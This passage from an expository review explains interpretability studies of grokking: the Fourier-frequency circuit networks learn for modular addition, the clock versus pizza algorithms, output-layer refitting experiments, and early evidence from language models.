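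| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 23 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

### Removing and isolating the frequencies

A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. But a formula can fit a network's outputs this closely without describing how the network produces them, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the trained network. If the formula describes the network's computation, ten directions in its internal activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, should carry everything the output layer needs.

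| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove nearly everything but the five frequencies from the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers equal probability would result in a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. Unlike a successful probe, this test shows that the network uses the information. Four more networks with different seeds showed the same pattern with different frequencies.

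Nanda and colleagues also examined the internals of networks trained on larger shares of the table, which is rarely done along a learning curve. The networks in the next table all got more than 99.95% of held-out pairs right.

| Training fraction | Frequencies used | Variation in logits explained |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17, 43, 49, 55 | 94.9% |
| 50% | 2, 17, 31, 41, 44 | 91.2% |
| 60% | 2, 23, 34, 51 | 96.4% |
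| 70% | 14, 15, 26 | 99.0% |
| 80% | 38, 41 | 63.9% |
| 90% | 3, 26, 34, 43 | 98.6% |

The learning curve over this range is flat, and the researchers concluded that every network used a version of the same algorithm. But for the network trained on 80% of the table, the formula fails to account for more than a third of the variation in the logits, so something else in that network also affected its outputs. There is only one network per fraction, so the cause could be the seed. The comparison leaves out the networks trained on 10% and 20% of the table, which had not generalized after 40,000 steps. A learning curve is least informative for these networks, since they may or may not have begun to build the same circuit.

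### A circuit that forms before accuracy rises

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back through the training run and measure how far the circuit had developed at each step. They used two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when the logits contain only the five frequencies. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task by itself.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit for answers it had previously memorized.

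For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized its training pairs and hardly used the five frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and held-out losses stayed flat. Held-out loss then dropped suddenly between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. A learning curve made from runs of 9,000 steps would therefore show failure at a training fraction of 30%, although the network had already built much of the circuit.

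*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) shows the same gradual change in a simpler task, where it is easier to see. A network received 30 ones and zeros and was trained to predict whether the first three digits contained an odd number of ones. A general solution doesn't use the other 27 digits, so the parameters attached to them show how much memorization remains. Most parameters moved smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one, but held-out loss fell sharply when weight decay removed the last connections to the irrelevant digits.

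Neither study offers a way to predict the rise in accuracy on an unfamiliar task. Restricted and excluded loss depend on frequencies that the researchers identified in the trained network, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when accuracy would jump.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks can get every held-out pair right but compute the answers differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the method above (the "clock"). Others also placed the numbers on circles but then took the midpoint between the points for a and b (the "pizza").

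A 12-hour dial shows how the pizza works. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint between 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both pairs add up to 6 on the dial, and both midpoints lie on the line from 3 through the center to 9. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. For numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, the midpoint is the center, which lies on every line and so doesn't identify the answer.

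The formulas for the logits differ by one factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite. Pizza networks reduce this problem by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave more than 91%. A clock network with three circles got 100%.

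A held-out score of 100% doesn't show which method a network uses, but Zhong and colleagues found several ways to tell the methods apart. In the pizza network, the logit for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b, while in the clock network it mostly did not. After the researchers isolated a circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

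The method a network learned depended on its architecture. The clock method has to multiply quantities derived from a and b, which a transformer's attention mechanism can do. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary ReLU units can easily compute. When the researchers gradually replaced attention with a plain sum, networks switched from the clock method to the pizza method. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6–12% of deeper ones, passed a strict test for circular representations. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along a line or a more complicated curve.

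A clock network and a pizza network that both answer the whole table correctly have the same concept in the sense used so far. Accuracy doesn't show what each network represents on the way to an answer. The clock computes the angle of the sum regardless of how far apart the two numbers are, while the pizza's signal for the sum also depends on that distance. This difference would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse a network's representation of the sum or predict its mistakes after damage.

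Later researchers dispute whether these are two different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and several frequencies together leave one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue from hundreds of circuits that the two designs learn equivalent representations.

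The measured differences between the logits remain despite these papers' findings. Two programs can follow the same general strategy but differ in their details, so whether two networks "use the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes. A researcher who claims that two networks use the same algorithm should state that level of detail.

### Refitting the output layer

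Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested whether a network's features become useful before its answers improve. In their main experiment, they trained 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units, on 768 of the 961 pairs of numbers modulo 31. Every 500 steps, they fitted a new output layer to the current hidden layer, using only the training pairs. They scored this new layer on the 193 held-out pairs but never put it into the network, so it could not affect training.

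The refitted layer first scored 90% at step 6,500 in all 20 runs. The networks first reached 90% more than 3,000 steps later, between steps 9,631 and 11,665, so their features were good enough for accurate answers well before the networks answered accurately. The training loss barely reflected this change. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, it varied by less than 8% and every training pair stayed correct, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

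Mirror pairs could have helped the refitted layer because the training fraction was 80%. About 149 of the 193 held-out pairs should have been mirror pairs, and answering only those correctly would give a score of 77%. The refitted layer's score was above 70% by step 6,000, and mirror pairs alone could account for that. A score of 90% requires 174 right answers, so at least about 25 of them must have been for pairs without a mirror.

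The experiment includes a control for the possibility that the refitted layer, like any probe, learned the task from its labels. Earlier in the same runs, the same fitting method with the same labels scored below 10%, so the labels alone were not enough and something in the hidden layer must have changed.

It is less clear what changed. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the share of variation in the hidden activity that depended only on the sum rose from about 2% to 12%, mostly because other activity declined. The total variation fell to about a fifth, while the part that depended on the sum grew by only 22–31%. The fitting method applies a fixed penalty to large weights, which has more effect as the activity shrinks. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore caution that the early success may partly reflect the scale of the features rather than new features.

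The refitted layer can also lag behind the network instead of leading it. In a one-block transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, the refitted layer reached 50% a median of 1,200 steps after the network did. The refit treated all 56 possible frequencies equally, although the network's activity contained only 7 to 13 of them at that point. When the researchers restricted the refit to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, it reached 50% a median of 700 steps before the network. A poor refit may therefore mean only that the researcher chose an unsuitable way to read the features.

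There is broader evidence that features begin to improve before held-out accuracy does. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied modular addition, rearrangements of five objects and a parity task. They measured how many random dimensions of a network's activity they had to keep for a linear boundary to separate the answers. A smaller number means the answers are easier to tell apart. For held-out examples, between 5% and 50% of the total decrease in this number came before held-out accuracy began to rise.

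An earlier study had reported grokking on handwritten digits, using 1,000 of the 60,000 available images and initial parameters more than four times the usual size. Using the same method, Chou and colleagues found that the features got worse during the long delay, and a linear probe on them became less accurate. The late rise in accuracy was therefore misleading, because it did not come from steady hidden progress. With ordinary initial parameters and the full dataset, the delay disappeared. Zhu and colleagues also enlarged the initial parameters, so the delays in their film-review experiments may have a similar cause, though nobody has shown this.

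### Known rules and familiar patterns

Nanda and colleagues could look for angles because they knew the task was modular addition. An analysis that doesn't suit the rule can mislead. Earlier work on multiplication modulo a prime found networks using a dense mixture of frequencies, which suggested an algorithm harder to understand than the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the dense mixture was an artifact of looking for the frequencies that suit addition.

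The solution is to label each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it. Multiplying two numbers then means adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. With these labels, the transformer's representation of the numbers used only a few frequencies, and the researchers could see that the model was turning multiplication into addition. When researchers don't know the rule in advance, they may fail to find a simple pattern only because they looked for the wrong one.

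Finding the expected pattern isn't conclusive either. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network that began to generalize and then went back to memorizing, while its representation of the numbers stayed periodic. They also note that some networks solve modular addition with less circular representations. So a researcher who sees a circle still needs a removal test, or at least a held-out score, to show that the network uses it to add.

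The networks in these studies are also very small. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a single layer that performs one task, and they point out that larger models use many circuits to perform much harder tasks.

### Language models

No study of language models has yet matched the comparison across training fractions that Nanda and colleagues made for addition. Muckatira and colleagues come closest. They compared accuracy on grammar items whose deciding phrase had or had not appeared in the training text, and they also tracked the internal activity of a model with 60 million parameters. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the activity for the unacceptable sentence from the activity for the acceptable one. Averaging these differences over the pairs whose deciding phrase had appeared in the training text gives a direction that should point from bad grammar to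 good.

As the model learned to generalize, this direction separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences better among the unexposed items. The differences for individual pairs also spread over more dimensions, and the model's attention to the word that determines the correct form became concentrated in a few places. Over the same period, the number of bits needed to encode the unexposed phrases fell substantially for most kinds of grammar, then changed little. These results make it less likely that the rise in accuracy came only from how it was scored.

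These results are still much weaker than the evidence for addition. The researchers used the directions to diagnose changes but not to steer the model, so the results don't establish that the model relies on them. The study also tracks changes during training, and exposure to a phrase describes the test item, not the amount of training data. To check a learning curve as was done for addition, researchers would have to train separate language models on several amounts of text, including amounts too small for the model to succeed, and repeat the internal tests on each model.
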